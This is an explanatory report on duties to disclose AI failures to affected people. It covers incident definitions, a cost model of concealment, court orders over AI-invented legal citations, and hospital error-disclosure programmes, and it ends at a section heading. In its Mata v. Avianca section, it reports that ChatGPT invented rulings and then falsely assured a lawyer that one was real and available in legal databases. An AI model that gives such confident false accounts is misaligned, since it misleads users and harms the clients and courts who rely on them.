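# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Failures to the People They Affect

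## Who can be told about an AI failure, and why it matters

A mandatory disclosure duty requires an organisation to tell someone when an AI system it built or uses has failed. Legislators in several countries have begun to write such duties, and older rules in medicine, data protection and the courts already cover some AI errors. The duties differ most in who must be told. The new AI laws mostly require organisations to tell a public authority, and the person harmed may have no way of discovering the failure on their own.

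Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans. The system marks a scan as clear although it shows a small tumour, and the patient goes home reassured. Four months later, the hospital finds the mistake during a routine check of the software, but the patient still does not know about it.

The hospital could send the patient an individual notice, a message telling an affected party that a failure occurred and how it concerns them. It could file a regulator report with a health authority, which may keep the report confidential. It could also make a public disclosure, with or without naming the patient. If a listed company owns the hospital, securities law may require that company to warn its investors.

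These messages are poor substitutes for one another. A health authority that receives a report may order a repair that protects future patients, while this patient's tumour keeps growing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that governments can keep such reports confidential to protect proprietary information, so the patient may not hear of the failure from the authority. A public statement that "some scans" were wrong alerts the patient only if they read it and suspect that theirs was one of them.

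Notice to investors is further still from the patient's needs. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when buying, selling or holding a security. One missed tumour is unlikely to be material to a large hospital chain. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Coverage was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 2% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. These figures are generous, because a general warning that AI might produce inaccurate output counted as coverage. Companies reported the incident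 itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. The incidents came from databases that rely on press reports, so failures that never reached the press are missing from the count.

Telling patients that a hospital uses AI is also different from disclosing a failure. A consent form can give every patient the same notice before anything has happened, whereas disclosure tells particular people about a failure after it occurs. A hospital can do either without the other. It can advertise that software reads its scans but not tell a patient that the software missed a tumour, or it can tell the patient about the tumour but not that software missed it.

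### What counts as a failure, and whom it affects

The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, or a chain of events, in which the making, use or breakdown of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

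- (a) injury to people or harm to their health;
- (b) disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) breaches of human rights, or of laws that safeguard fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

The definition counts mental health as health, and money and an organisation's reputation as property, but the harm must have occurred. If a radiologist had spotted the tumour before the patient left the building, the software's error would have been a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classifies near misses as "AI hazards" instead. The duties in EU and California law apply to narrower categories, called "serious incidents" in the EU and "critical safety incidents" in California.

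An affected party is any person or organisation whose interests an AI failure harmed or put at risk, whether or not they used the system. The patient in the example is an affected party even though only the radiologist used the software. Organisations can be in the same position. Allmendinger and colleagues describe independent Turkish news outlets that lost 60–80% of their traffic from Google after it changed its search algorithms, a system in which the outlets had no say.

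Not all official forms cover such people. The OECD's reporting framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has separate boxes for people reporting as a user and as an "affected stakeholder", and its list of affected groups includes children, workers, businesses and the general public. The European Commission's template, by contrast, focuses narrowly on users, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Read strictly, it would exclude the patient with the tumour. Seven of the OECD form's 29 fields are compulsory, but the field for affected groups is optional, and no field records whether anyone has told those groups what happened.

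### Six features of a disclosure duty

Disclosure duties in medicine, data protection, the courts and AI law look very different, but six features are enough to compare them. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical rule for the misread scan.

| Feature | What it settles | An imaginary rule for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who must hear of the failure | The patient |
| Trigger | Which event or finding starts the duty | A reviewer confirms that the software missed a tumour |
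| Deadline | How soon the message must go out | Ten days after the trigger |
| Content | What the message must say | What the software missed, what it means for treatment, whom to call |
| Disclosure protection | How far others may use the disclosure against whoever made it | No court may treat the letter as an admission of fault |
| Penalty | What silence costs | A fine for each patient left uninformed |

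A disclosure duty must also specify who owes it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company that built the software is the developer, which the EU calls the provider if it also places the system on the market. The deployer usually has the patient's address, while the developer is better placed to know whether the same flaw has misread scans at other hospitals. A duty that binds only one of them can fail because that organisation lacks information the other has.

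The trigger probably deserves the most suspicion, because the organisation that would have to disclose often decides whether the trigger has occurred. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how carmakers responded when the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents they had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, or denied that the defects were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the fault in question.

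Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, starting with whether a reporting system is meant for learning from failures or for holding someone responsible for them. They argue that one system rarely does both well, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose reports would be most informative. Individual notice has the same problem, because a letter that informs a patient of a failure also helps the patient's lawyer build a case against the sender.

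### Reasons for and against telling the affected party

The simplest reason to notify individuals is that they can then protect themselves. A patient who learns of the tumour in month four can start treatment that month. Anyone else who was notified would have to tell the patient before treatment could start.

Telling people about a failure also helps them seek a remedy. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to complain and to claim compensation when someone violates their privacy. These rights are of little use to a person who doesn't know that anything happened, and the time limit for a claim may pass before they find out.

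Respect is also a reason to tell people about a failure, even when they can do nothing with the news. If the cancer is past treatment, the letter changes nothing medically. Most people would still think the hospital owed the patient the letter, because the facts concern the patient's own body and the hospital has no business deciding that the patient is better off not knowing.

The deterrence argument for disclosure is that organisations take more care when their failures come to light. Allmendinger and colleagues cite findings that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit published them. Both findings concern public disclosure, so they support individual notice only indirectly. A private letter would instead have to deter failures by alerting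 someone who can complain or sue.

Affected people are also a source of information. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some failures with thinly spread effects come to light only when the people affected report them, because neither the developer nor the deployer can see them from inside. People who have heard about one failure know what another might look like.

One objection to mandatory disclosure is that it could alarm people needlessly. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI errors follow a similar pattern, a hospital that wrote to patients about every error would mostly frighten them about harmless ones, and patients might stop reading the letters. The usual answer is a harm threshold, a level of actual or likely harm below which disclosure isn't required.

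Finding everyone affected can also be expensive. The hospital may have to reread thousands of old scans to identify the patients whose scans the software misread. For some failures, such as widespread AI-made disinformation, nobody could list all the people who were misled. Individual notice therefore suits failures with identifiable victims and is of little use for the rest.

The last objection concerns liability. Wei and Heim found in their review that fear of legal consequences is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. Firms that expect lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records of what went wrong. The objections about alarm and cost concern where to set the threshold for disclosure. Liability is a harder problem, because a duty to disclose that exposes organisations to lawsuits may leave them knowing too little about a failure to inform the people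 affected.

### When concealment pays

Concealment means knowingly withholding a failure, or its important details, from someone entitled to them. The incentive to conceal can be described with three quantities. L is what the organisation would lose by disclosing the failure, through compensation, legal fees, lost customers and damage to its reputation. F is the extra penalty if someone discovers the concealment, and p is the probability that someone does.

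An organisation that discloses pays L for certain. One that conceals pays nothing if the secret holds and L + F if it does not, so its expected cost is p(L + F). Concealment therefore pays when

p(L + F) < L, or equivalently p < L / (L + F).

If L is $1 million and F is $4 million, the break-even value of p is 1/5, or 20%. If the hospital thinks the patient has a 10% chance of finding out, concealment costs it $500,000 on average, while disclosure costs $1 million. At a 30% chance, concealment costs $1.5 million on average, so disclosure is cheaper.

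For AI errors, the chance of discovery, p, may often be low. A patient whose tumour was missed never saw the scan, and the tumour may look new when it is eventually found. With p at 5%, the penalty F would have to exceed $19 million, nineteen times the cost of disclosure, before disclosure became cheaper than concealment. Courts and legislatures may be unwilling to impose penalties that large for a single error, but audits and whistleblowers can raise p instead.

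The remaining term that can be changed is L. Part of it is reputational, and *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a 2021 article, describes the result as a collective action problem in which no developer wants to publish its own incidents while it cannot trust competitors to publish theirs. Disclosure protection lowers the legal part. If protection halves the bill for a hospital that comes forward, to $500,000, while a hospital that hides the error and gets caught still faces the full $5 million, the break-even chance of getting caught drops from 20% to 10%. Physicians appear to respond to such protection. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded those reports from use in litigation. Their actual behavior may differ, and confidential reporting of this kind does not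 by itself inform patients.

The inequality leaves out the many doctors who disclose because they think it right, whatever p is. It also treats L as fixed, though harm can grow while the organisation stays quiet. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, sorted press accounts of AI incidents by how organisations and others responded, and added "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing list of responses. They argue that denial delays the information that regulators, courts and the public need, and so can prolong people's exposure to the harm, but they did not measure that effect. If four months of silence added $2 million to the patient's eventual claim, the hospital's break-even chance would fall from 20% to about 14%. A hospital confident of never being caught would ignore the $2 million, and the patient would bear the damage.

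### When an organisation can avoid finding out

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows about the tumour. Now suppose it can choose whether to check its software. The penalty F applies only to knowing concealment, so a hospital that never checks does not face it.

L is still $1 million and F is still $4 million, and the chance of outside discovery is 10% whether or not the hospital looks. Excluding the price of the check itself, a hospital that looks, finds the error and hides it expects to pay $500,000. A hospital that never looks expects to pay 10% of L, or $100,000, which is $400,000 less. If F rises to $10 million to deter concealment, hiding a known error costs $1.1 million on average, so a hospital that finds the error will disclose it and pay $1 million. The hospital that never looks still expects to pay $100,000. It now saves $900,000 by not looking, so a harsher penalty for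 concealment, on its own, has made not knowing more attractive.

Economists have studied a similar problem with pollution. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, begin with the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its own brewery in Colorado and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

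In their model, a firm must investigate before it can repair anything, and investigating raises the chance that the regulator learns of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is $1 million, and that the regulator learns of it half the time if the firm has investigated and a tenth of the time if it has not. If the fine is $2 million, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $1 million, which equals the harm, so it has the right incentive to repair. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay only $200,000. It will investigate and repair only if doing both costs less than that, even though the repair would spare others $1 million in harm. Firms are also deterred by the chance of finding a harm that costs more to repair than the damage it causes, because finding it brings them no benefit and raises their risk of a fine.

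Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more heavily if they did not investigate. With the numbers above, a $10 million fine for the firm that did not investigate would raise its expected cost to the full $1 million. Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm searched, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using signs that regulators can observe: how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm took corrective action.

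American environmental law mostly took the other approach and rewarded firms that looked for their own violations. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine based on the seriousness of the violation if a firm found the problem through systematic audits, disclosed it within ten days and corrected it within sixty, among other conditions. The waiver did not apply if the violation had caused or might cause serious harm. Many states went further by making audit findings privileged, so that opponents could not use them as evidence, or by granting immunity for violations that firms found and corrected.

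Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, found that privilege tended to reduce pollution because it encouraged firms to audit themselves, while sweeping immunity raised toxic pollution because it weakened their reason to prevent it. This result comes from factories and may not carry over to AI in hospitals. If it does, a legislator would do better to shield the hospital's software audit from use in court than to give the hospital immunity for missing the tumour. Even that would put the patient at a disadvantage, because the patient's lawyer would want the audit more than any other document in the case.

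## Court orders on citations invented by AI

Since June 2023, American judges have ordered lawyers to tell people about AI errors. Most of the errors are citations in court filings to rulings that do not exist. Lawyers cite earlier rulings to persuade a judge that the law supports their client. An invented ruling wastes the other side's time and money. It can also mislead the judge and ruin the case of a client who does not know how the lawyer did the research.

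Invented citations are much easier to discover than a missed tumour. The filing goes to an opponent who has good reason to attack it, and anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two. The chance of getting caught, which decides whether concealment is worthwhile, should be high, but some lawyers have still tried to hide the error.

### How a language model invents a ruling

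A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. American case citations follow a rigid form: two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on thousands of these citations can produce one in the correct form for a ruling that does not exist. Unless the developer adds a search tool, nothing compares the citation with a list of real rulings.

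In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel examined in detail one of the rulings ChatGPT had invented, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Its volume and page number belong to a different case from a different court, and its docket number belongs to a third case. The three judges named on the opinion were real, though one of them sits on another court. The fake opinion also cited other rulings, several of which do not exist.

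The lawyer's prompts made invented cases more likely. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it, then asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases. He worded each request as if such rulings existed, so the most likely continuation was a ruling that fitted. When he asked whether Varghese was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. ChatGPT produced that reply by the same process as the citation, so the reply could not confirm that the case existed.

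Many legal research tools now search a database of real rulings before they write an answer. This makes them less likely to invent rulings, but they can still misdescribe real ones. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated both errors as hallucinations. The court cited tests by Magesh and colleagues in which two leading legal tools hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their answers in 2024, though those rates may well have fallen since. The judges thought misdescribed rulings might prove more dangerous than invented ones, because a reader has to study the ruling to notice the error. Misdescriptions are therefore probably much less likely to be discovered.

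### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, wrote the response using ChatGPT for all the substantive arguments. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited.

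Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the rulings, but Mata's lawyers did not withdraw any of them. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by claiming to be on vacation, although Schwartz was the one away. LoDuca then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written, saying they were what an "online database" made available. Schwartz did not acknowledge that the cases were fake and came from ChatGPT until May 25, after Castel had threatened sanctions.

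Schwartz said in his defence that he had never imagined a website could make up cases, and that he supposed the missing ones were unpublished or hard to get. Castel did not believe him, because Schwartz had searched for Varghese himself, failed to find it, and said nothing. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He added that matters would look "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

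Castel also ordered the lawyers to send letters within 14 days to put "the most directly affected persons" on notice. The letter to Mata had to include the sanction order, the hearing transcript and the April filing that contained the fake opinions. The lawyers also had to write to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented ruling and enclose a copy of that ruling. They had to file copies of all the letters to show the court that they had sent them. The judges fit the definition of an affected party well, because none of them had used ChatGPT or had anything to do with the lawsuit.

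Castel refused to order an apology because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology", and left the lawyers to decide whether to apologize. This seems right. A court can check that a letter contains the facts and reached the right address, but it cannot check remorse, and a recipient who knows that the apology was compulsory learns nothing from it.

In *Mata*, the judge's own finding triggered the duty to disclose, so the lawyers could not escape it by deciding that nothing had gone wrong. But waiting for that finding delayed disclosure. The letter to Mata was not due until July 6, sixteen weeks after Avianca first questioned the cases.

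### Notice to people in other cases

Two years later, judges began ordering lawyers to notify people whom the invented citations had not affected. *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerned a prisoner's lawsuit against the former head of the state's prisons. A partner at Butler Snow, the firm defending the official, had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions, and the prisoner's lawyers found five that were false. The defence lawyers admitted the error within days. The court reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case, and told them to give a copy of its order to people involved in each of their other cases.

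*Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* followed in Mississippi in December 2025. According to *Lazy and Sanctioned* (Langham, 2025), an associate had used the chatbot Grok to research and draft a brief for Mr. Billups that contained one invented ruling and several misdescribed ones. An opposing lawyer had caught similar errors in her work in March, after which she and two partners took a course on AI ethics and the firm restricted the tools its lawyers could use.

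Courts issued two more orders in June 2026. In *Lnu*, two immigration lawyers had passed off invented rulings as typing errors. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, concerned a dispute over legal fees in which the lawyers on both sides had filed invented citations.

| Case | Whom the lawyers had to notify | Whom the court notified itself |
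|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Their client; each judge falsely named as an author | No one |
| *Johnson* (July 2025) | Clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases; every lawyer at their firm | Lawyers' licensing authorities |
| *Billups* (December 2025) | Judges in all their pending cases | Mississippi's licensing authorities |
| *Lnu* (June 2026) | Same groups as in *Johnson* | Lawyers' licensing authorities |
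| *Withers* (June 2026) | No one, though the judge expected them to tell their clients of their removal | Three state bars; judges in two other cases |

The people who received the letters in *Mata* learned of a failure that concerned them. A client in an unrelated case who receives the *Johnson* order learns that their lawyer filed false citations elsewhere, but not whether the same thing happened in their own case. The Alabama court intended the copies as a warning, so that other clients, lawyers and judges could decide whether their own proceedings needed protection. The warning is useful, but recipients have to check their own cases themselves.

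The *Billups* order applied to fewer people but imposed more requirements. Judge Sharion Aycock required the firm to audit every substantive filing the associate had signed since taking that position, and to report each invented or misdescribed ruling and what the firm had done to correct it. All three lawyers had to certify the results under oath. According to Langham, the firm had by then found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations. A client can learn from such an audit that a particular brief was wrong, although the report goes to the court.

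Without waiting for such an order, Butler Snow hired another law firm to examine every filing with citations that the lawyers concerned had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. The results helped persuade the judge that she did not need to suspend anyone. The review helped these lawyers because the court already knew about one failure and was deciding how far to trust them, whereas a hospital may be better off if it never audits its software.

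Wide notice can be out of proportion to the error. A lawyer with eighty open cases might have to write to eighty clients and their opponents about one bad motion, and some of those clients might drop a lawyer who had served them well. The letters may also add little, since sanction orders are public. AEI, an American think tank, describes a judge who raised lawyer Michael Morgan's 2025 Wyoming sanction over eight invented cases while considering whether to let him appear in court. But a client who has no reason to search for their own lawyer's name will probably hear of a sanction only if somebody writes to them.

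In *Withers*, Judge Aycock, who had also decided *Billups*, relied less on letters. The lawyers told her that their clients already knew about the problem, and she ordered no further notice of it. But she asked for the clients' mailing addresses so that the court could write to them directly about the case. The clients therefore no longer depended entirely on the lawyers she had just removed.

### What lawyers owe their own clients

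A lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, whether or not a court orders sanctions. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, explained this duty in Formal Opinion 481 (2018). An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably lead the client to consider changing lawyers even if it did no harm.

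The second test sets a low threshold for harm, and most invented citations probably meet it. A client might well think about leaving a lawyer who did not read the cases in the brief, even if the judge had ignored the paragraph that cited them. However, the duty covers only current clients. If an audit like the one in *Billups* turns up an invented ruling in a case that closed last year, the opinion does not require the lawyer to tell the former client. The opinion is also advisory, and each state's own rules bind the lawyers there.

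The lawyer is the first to decide whether the error was material, and a letter telling the client about it may lead to a malpractice claim. The hospital faced the same conflict with its patient. Nobody outside the firm can easily tell whether the client has been told, which is one reason for a judge to order the letter and ask for a copy.

These errors can seriously harm clients. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York imposed a sanction that ended a case after a lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, as the National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports. Berg's *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (2026) reports that in April the Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal over briefs with inaccurate citations, which the court attributed to AI. Both clients in *Withers* lost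 their lawyers and their trial date. If the plaintiff did not find a new lawyer or announce by August 7 that he would represent himself, the judge would dismiss his case. In *Lnu*, however, the court had already ruled in the clients' favour in November 2025, despite the invented citations.

Yet clients who know about the error do not always leave. The lawyer in charge promptly told Alabama's prison authorities about the fake citations, and they kept him on. Mr. Billups also knew, and when the firm broke up he chose to stay with one of its partners. The judges removed the lawyers in both cases. Individual notice gives clients a choice, and a client may sensibly keep an experienced lawyer who made one bad mistake. But notice does little for the opponents and judges who would have to check that lawyer's next brief, and the Alabama court gave this as one reason a fine would not be enough.

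### The opposing lawyer's part

Judges increasingly expect the other side to find and report these errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for invented citations and quotations. The ABA Journal reports that the court also refused to award legal fees to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not alerted it and seemed to have noticed the problem only when the judges raised it. In *Billups*, Aycock told the school district's lawyers that they could have flagged the errors and that she expected all parties to flag AI misuse in future. LexBlog notes that she cautioned them without sanctioning them.

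The argument for this duty is mainly practical. A competent lawyer already reads the important cases in an opponent's brief to answer them, and the client benefits if they turn out to be fake. The prisoner's lawyers in *Johnson* and the airline's lawyers in *Mata* questioned the citations without prompting from a judge.

Relying on opposing lawyers to catch invented citations shifts costs onto people who did nothing wrong. Anyone can generate a false brief with a click, but the opponent has to check each citation and bill a client for the time. It is also an unreliable safeguard. A lawyer may see little point in checking a citation on a side issue. The US government's lawyers did not flag the invented rulings in *Lnu*, and in *Withers* the judge had to find the fake citations from both sides herself.

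### Admitting the error and denying it

The Ninth Circuit has described most fully what an adequate admission requires. A lawyer who has filed hallucinated material must immediately notify the court and opposing lawyers, describe the type of error, and explain how it happened. The court does not include notifying the client, presumably because other professional rules cover that.

The two lawyers in *Lnu* had a better opportunity than most to disclose the error, because one of them found the invented rulings himself while preparing for the hearing, and the other side had said nothing about them. Instead, the two lawyers filed a motion that called the citations "typographical errors" and offered real cases with similar names as replacements. At the hearing, the same lawyer denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. An unlicensed employee had written the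 briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

Even after the court had threatened sanctions, one of the two lawyers filed a correction in another case that listed two invented rulings as "errors" and supplied replacements. The judges held that this was not enough, because the lawyer had vouched that the cases existed by signing the first brief, and substituting real ones did not retract that claim. They fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months, saying the penalties were severe because of the repeated lack of candour. They wrote that a lighter penalty might have been enough if the first motion had disclosed the AI use and apologised for the failure to check.

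Other judges have said much the same, including Castel in *Mata* and the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), which Aycock quotes in *Withers*. The penalties show a less clear pattern. The Alabama court compared earlier cases and found that lawyers who had first defended their fake citations paid $5,000 in *Mata* and $1,500 in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). In five cases where the lawyers promptly accepted responsibility, the fines ranged from $500 to $3,000. In a sixth, two firms had to pay $31,100 of the other side's costs. Judging by these cases, promptly accepting responsibility saved a lawyer perhaps a couple of thousand dollars, and sometimes nothing.

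Prompt admission did not protect the lawyers in *Johnson* either. The judge thought the usual fines too weak and removed them from the case. In *Withers* the two lawyers who had used AI admitted it once the judge had found the fakes. She fined them $2,500 and $3,500 and barred both from her district for two years, which is arguably harsher than the sanction for the lawyers who lied in *Lnu*. Aycock's sanctions against two groups of lawyers on the same day in December 2025 allow a closer comparison. The *Billups* lawyers had admitted the AI use, told their client and reported themselves to the state bar, and she removed them from the case but did not fine them. In the other case she strongly suspected that AI had invented the citations, which suggests that the lawyer had not admitted it, and the sanction came to more than $20,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000,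 Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The two cases differed in other ways, so candour may explain only part of the difference in sanctions.

All of these comparisons probably understate the benefit of admitting a fake citation early. A lawyer who spots one, tells everyone involved the same day and withdraws the brief may never face a sanctions hearing, so there would be no order to include in the comparison.

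### When the error is in the judge's order

In July 2025 two federal judges replaced or withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. One of them, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and described allegations that nobody had made. Two days later the court sent the lawyers on both sides a corrected version and a notice that blamed "clerical errors", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The state's lawyers asked him to put the original back on the record and explain what had happened. He refused and said he had no obligation to preserve a superseded order.

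Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. The parties learned only that he had entered it in error. The parties to both cases learned the cause about three months later, in October, from the judges' letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked them about AI. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and Neals wrote that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT.

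"Clerical errors" is uncomfortably close to "typographical errors", the phrase that later helped get two lawyers suspended in *Lnu*. The *Lnu* standard applies to lawyers, and neither judge sits in the Ninth Circuit, but it is hard to see why a party deserves a fuller account of a false citation in an opponent's brief than of one in a ruling that binds them. Judges have a reason to keep their drafting private, because they need to try out arguments with their staff and change their minds. Wingate could also say that he fixed the order within days. But a party deciding whether to appeal would want to know whether software had written other parts of the ruling, and the judge could have told them in one sentence without revealing his deliberations.

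An opposing lawyer can report a fake citation to the judge, who can order whoever filed it to write letters. When the judge made the error, the parties can appeal or file a complaint, but nobody in the courtroom can order the judge to explain it. Parties have received an explanation because a senator asked for one.

### Do the orders deter anyone?

The best count of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. In May 2025 it held 120 cases, according to Business Insider: 10 from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from the first five months of 2025. By October 10, 2026, the total was about eighteen times as large. Vaquill AI (2026) puts it at 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the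 United States.

The sanctions may seem to have failed. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive. The Alabama court reasoned in its decision that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

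A rise in recorded cases does not show that lawyers are becoming less careful. The number of cases depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those contain an invention, and how often a court notices the invention and says so in a decision. Suppose that in one year lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs, 2% contain an invented ruling, and courts catch a quarter of them. The database gains 50 cases. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, 1% contain an invented ruling, and courts catch half of them. The database then gains 500 cases, ten times as many, although the share of briefs with an invented ruling has halved.

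The use of AI in court filings and the detection of invented citations have both probably increased. Far more people use AI than in 2023, and judges now search for citations themselves and criticize opponents who don't. The database also covers people who represent themselves, many of whom have probably never heard of *Mata*. A fall in the database's count would not prove that sanctions work either, since lawyers might only have switched from inventing rulings to misdescribing real ones, which is harder to catch.

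Repeat offenders provide better evidence, though it is limited. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologised to Aycock in person in January 2026. In March she filed two documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. The associate in *Billups* had already taken a course on the subject. Embarrassment and training did not stop them. But both repeated the error before any judge had ordered them to notify people in their other cases, so their conduct doesn't show whether wide notice works. Nor does any database list the lawyers who learned from their first mistake.

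A fair test would need a sample of ordinary filings. A court could pick a few hundred briefs at random each year, check every citation, and compare the error rate with that of a similar court where judges only impose fines. The checking would take some clerks a few weeks and would also catch misdescribed rulings that the other side had missed.

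## Telling patients about medical errors in American hospitals

Most medical errors never reach a judge who could order someone to write a letter. In *Letting Some Light In*, a review on the legal site Jotwell, Engstrom (2019) estimates that some 800,000 hospital patients in the United States suffer preventable medical injuries each year. Only 2–3% of people hurt by a medical error ever seek compensation, even informally. Some of the rest know about the error and let it go, but many probably never find out.

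For more than 25 years, American hospitals have experimented with telling patients about medical errors, and researchers have tracked what happened to lawsuits, costs and error reports. The main studies predate modern medical AI, but a patient is in much the same position whether a radiologist or software missed the tumour.

### Deny and defend

Hospitals traditionally responded to errors by admitting nothing and fighting any claim that followed, an approach known as "deny and defend". The University of Michigan Health System worked this way until 2001, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010). When a claim arrived, the hospital typically passed it to a defence lawyer, and a committee eventually advised whether to settle or go to trial. The process started only when a patient complained,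 so patients who didn't suspect an error weren't told about it.

Engstrom reports that doctors win about three-quarters of malpractice jury trials and that roughly 40% of patients who hire a lawyer recover no money.

Hospitals had a financial incentive to stay silent about errors. If an injured patient has a 3% chance of making a claim, disclosure is cheaper than concealment only if the penalty for concealment is more than about 32 times the cost of disclosure. Kachalia and colleagues cite an earlier modelling study that concluded disclosure might raise hospitals' liability costs.

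Money was only part of the reason doctors didn't tell patients about errors. *Recognition of medical error* (Miziara and Miziara, 2025), a literature review, notes that an error can also threaten a doctor's sense of competence, and that some doctors respond by avoiding talking to the patient about it. It cites studies in which doctors disclosed only about 30% of harmful errors to patients.

### How a communication-and-resolution programme works

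A communication-and-resolution programme is a hospital's standing procedure for telling patients about injuries, investigating them and offering payment where the hospital was at fault. Programmes vary, but the Michigan programme and a Massachusetts one called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution) follow roughly these steps:

1. Someone reports an injury. At Michigan this can be an employee, the patient, a relative or the patient's lawyer. CARe mainly covers injuries that prolonged a hospital stay, required an invasive procedure or led to at least three outpatient visits.
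2. Staff tell the patient that something went wrong and that the hospital is investigating.
3. Investigators establish what happened and whether the care was good enough. Michigan uses risk managers with clinical backgrounds, who also deal with the patient's concerns as the facts come in.
4. The hospital explains its conclusions, even if it found no error.
5. If the hospital was at fault, it apologises.
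6. The hospital offers compensation. Under CARe, the insurer first reviews cases in which negligence caused the harm, and then the hospital meets the patient and family, who may bring a lawyer.
7. The hospital changes its practice to prevent a repeat.

The first step is the most doubtful for the patient with the missed tumour. The hospital found the mistake in a routine software check, so whoever ran the check would have to recognise it as an injury to a patient and report it. The injury might also fall below CARe's usual threshold. If the tumour needs the same operation in month four as it would have in month one, the harm may be a worse chance of survival, with no extra procedure or longer stay.

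Hospitals have found it harder to apologize and pay than to disclose errors. The AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes New York hospitals that had some success with disclosure but struggled with the other two. They worried that courts could admit their apologies as evidence, that talk of compensation would encourage claims, and that negotiating with patients who had no lawyer might look coercive. The last worry seems justified, because the hospital knows much better than the patient what a claim is worth. At Michigan, many patients' lawyers charge by the hour when the hospital has admitted an error, which costs the patient less than giving up a share of the payment.

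### The University of Michigan

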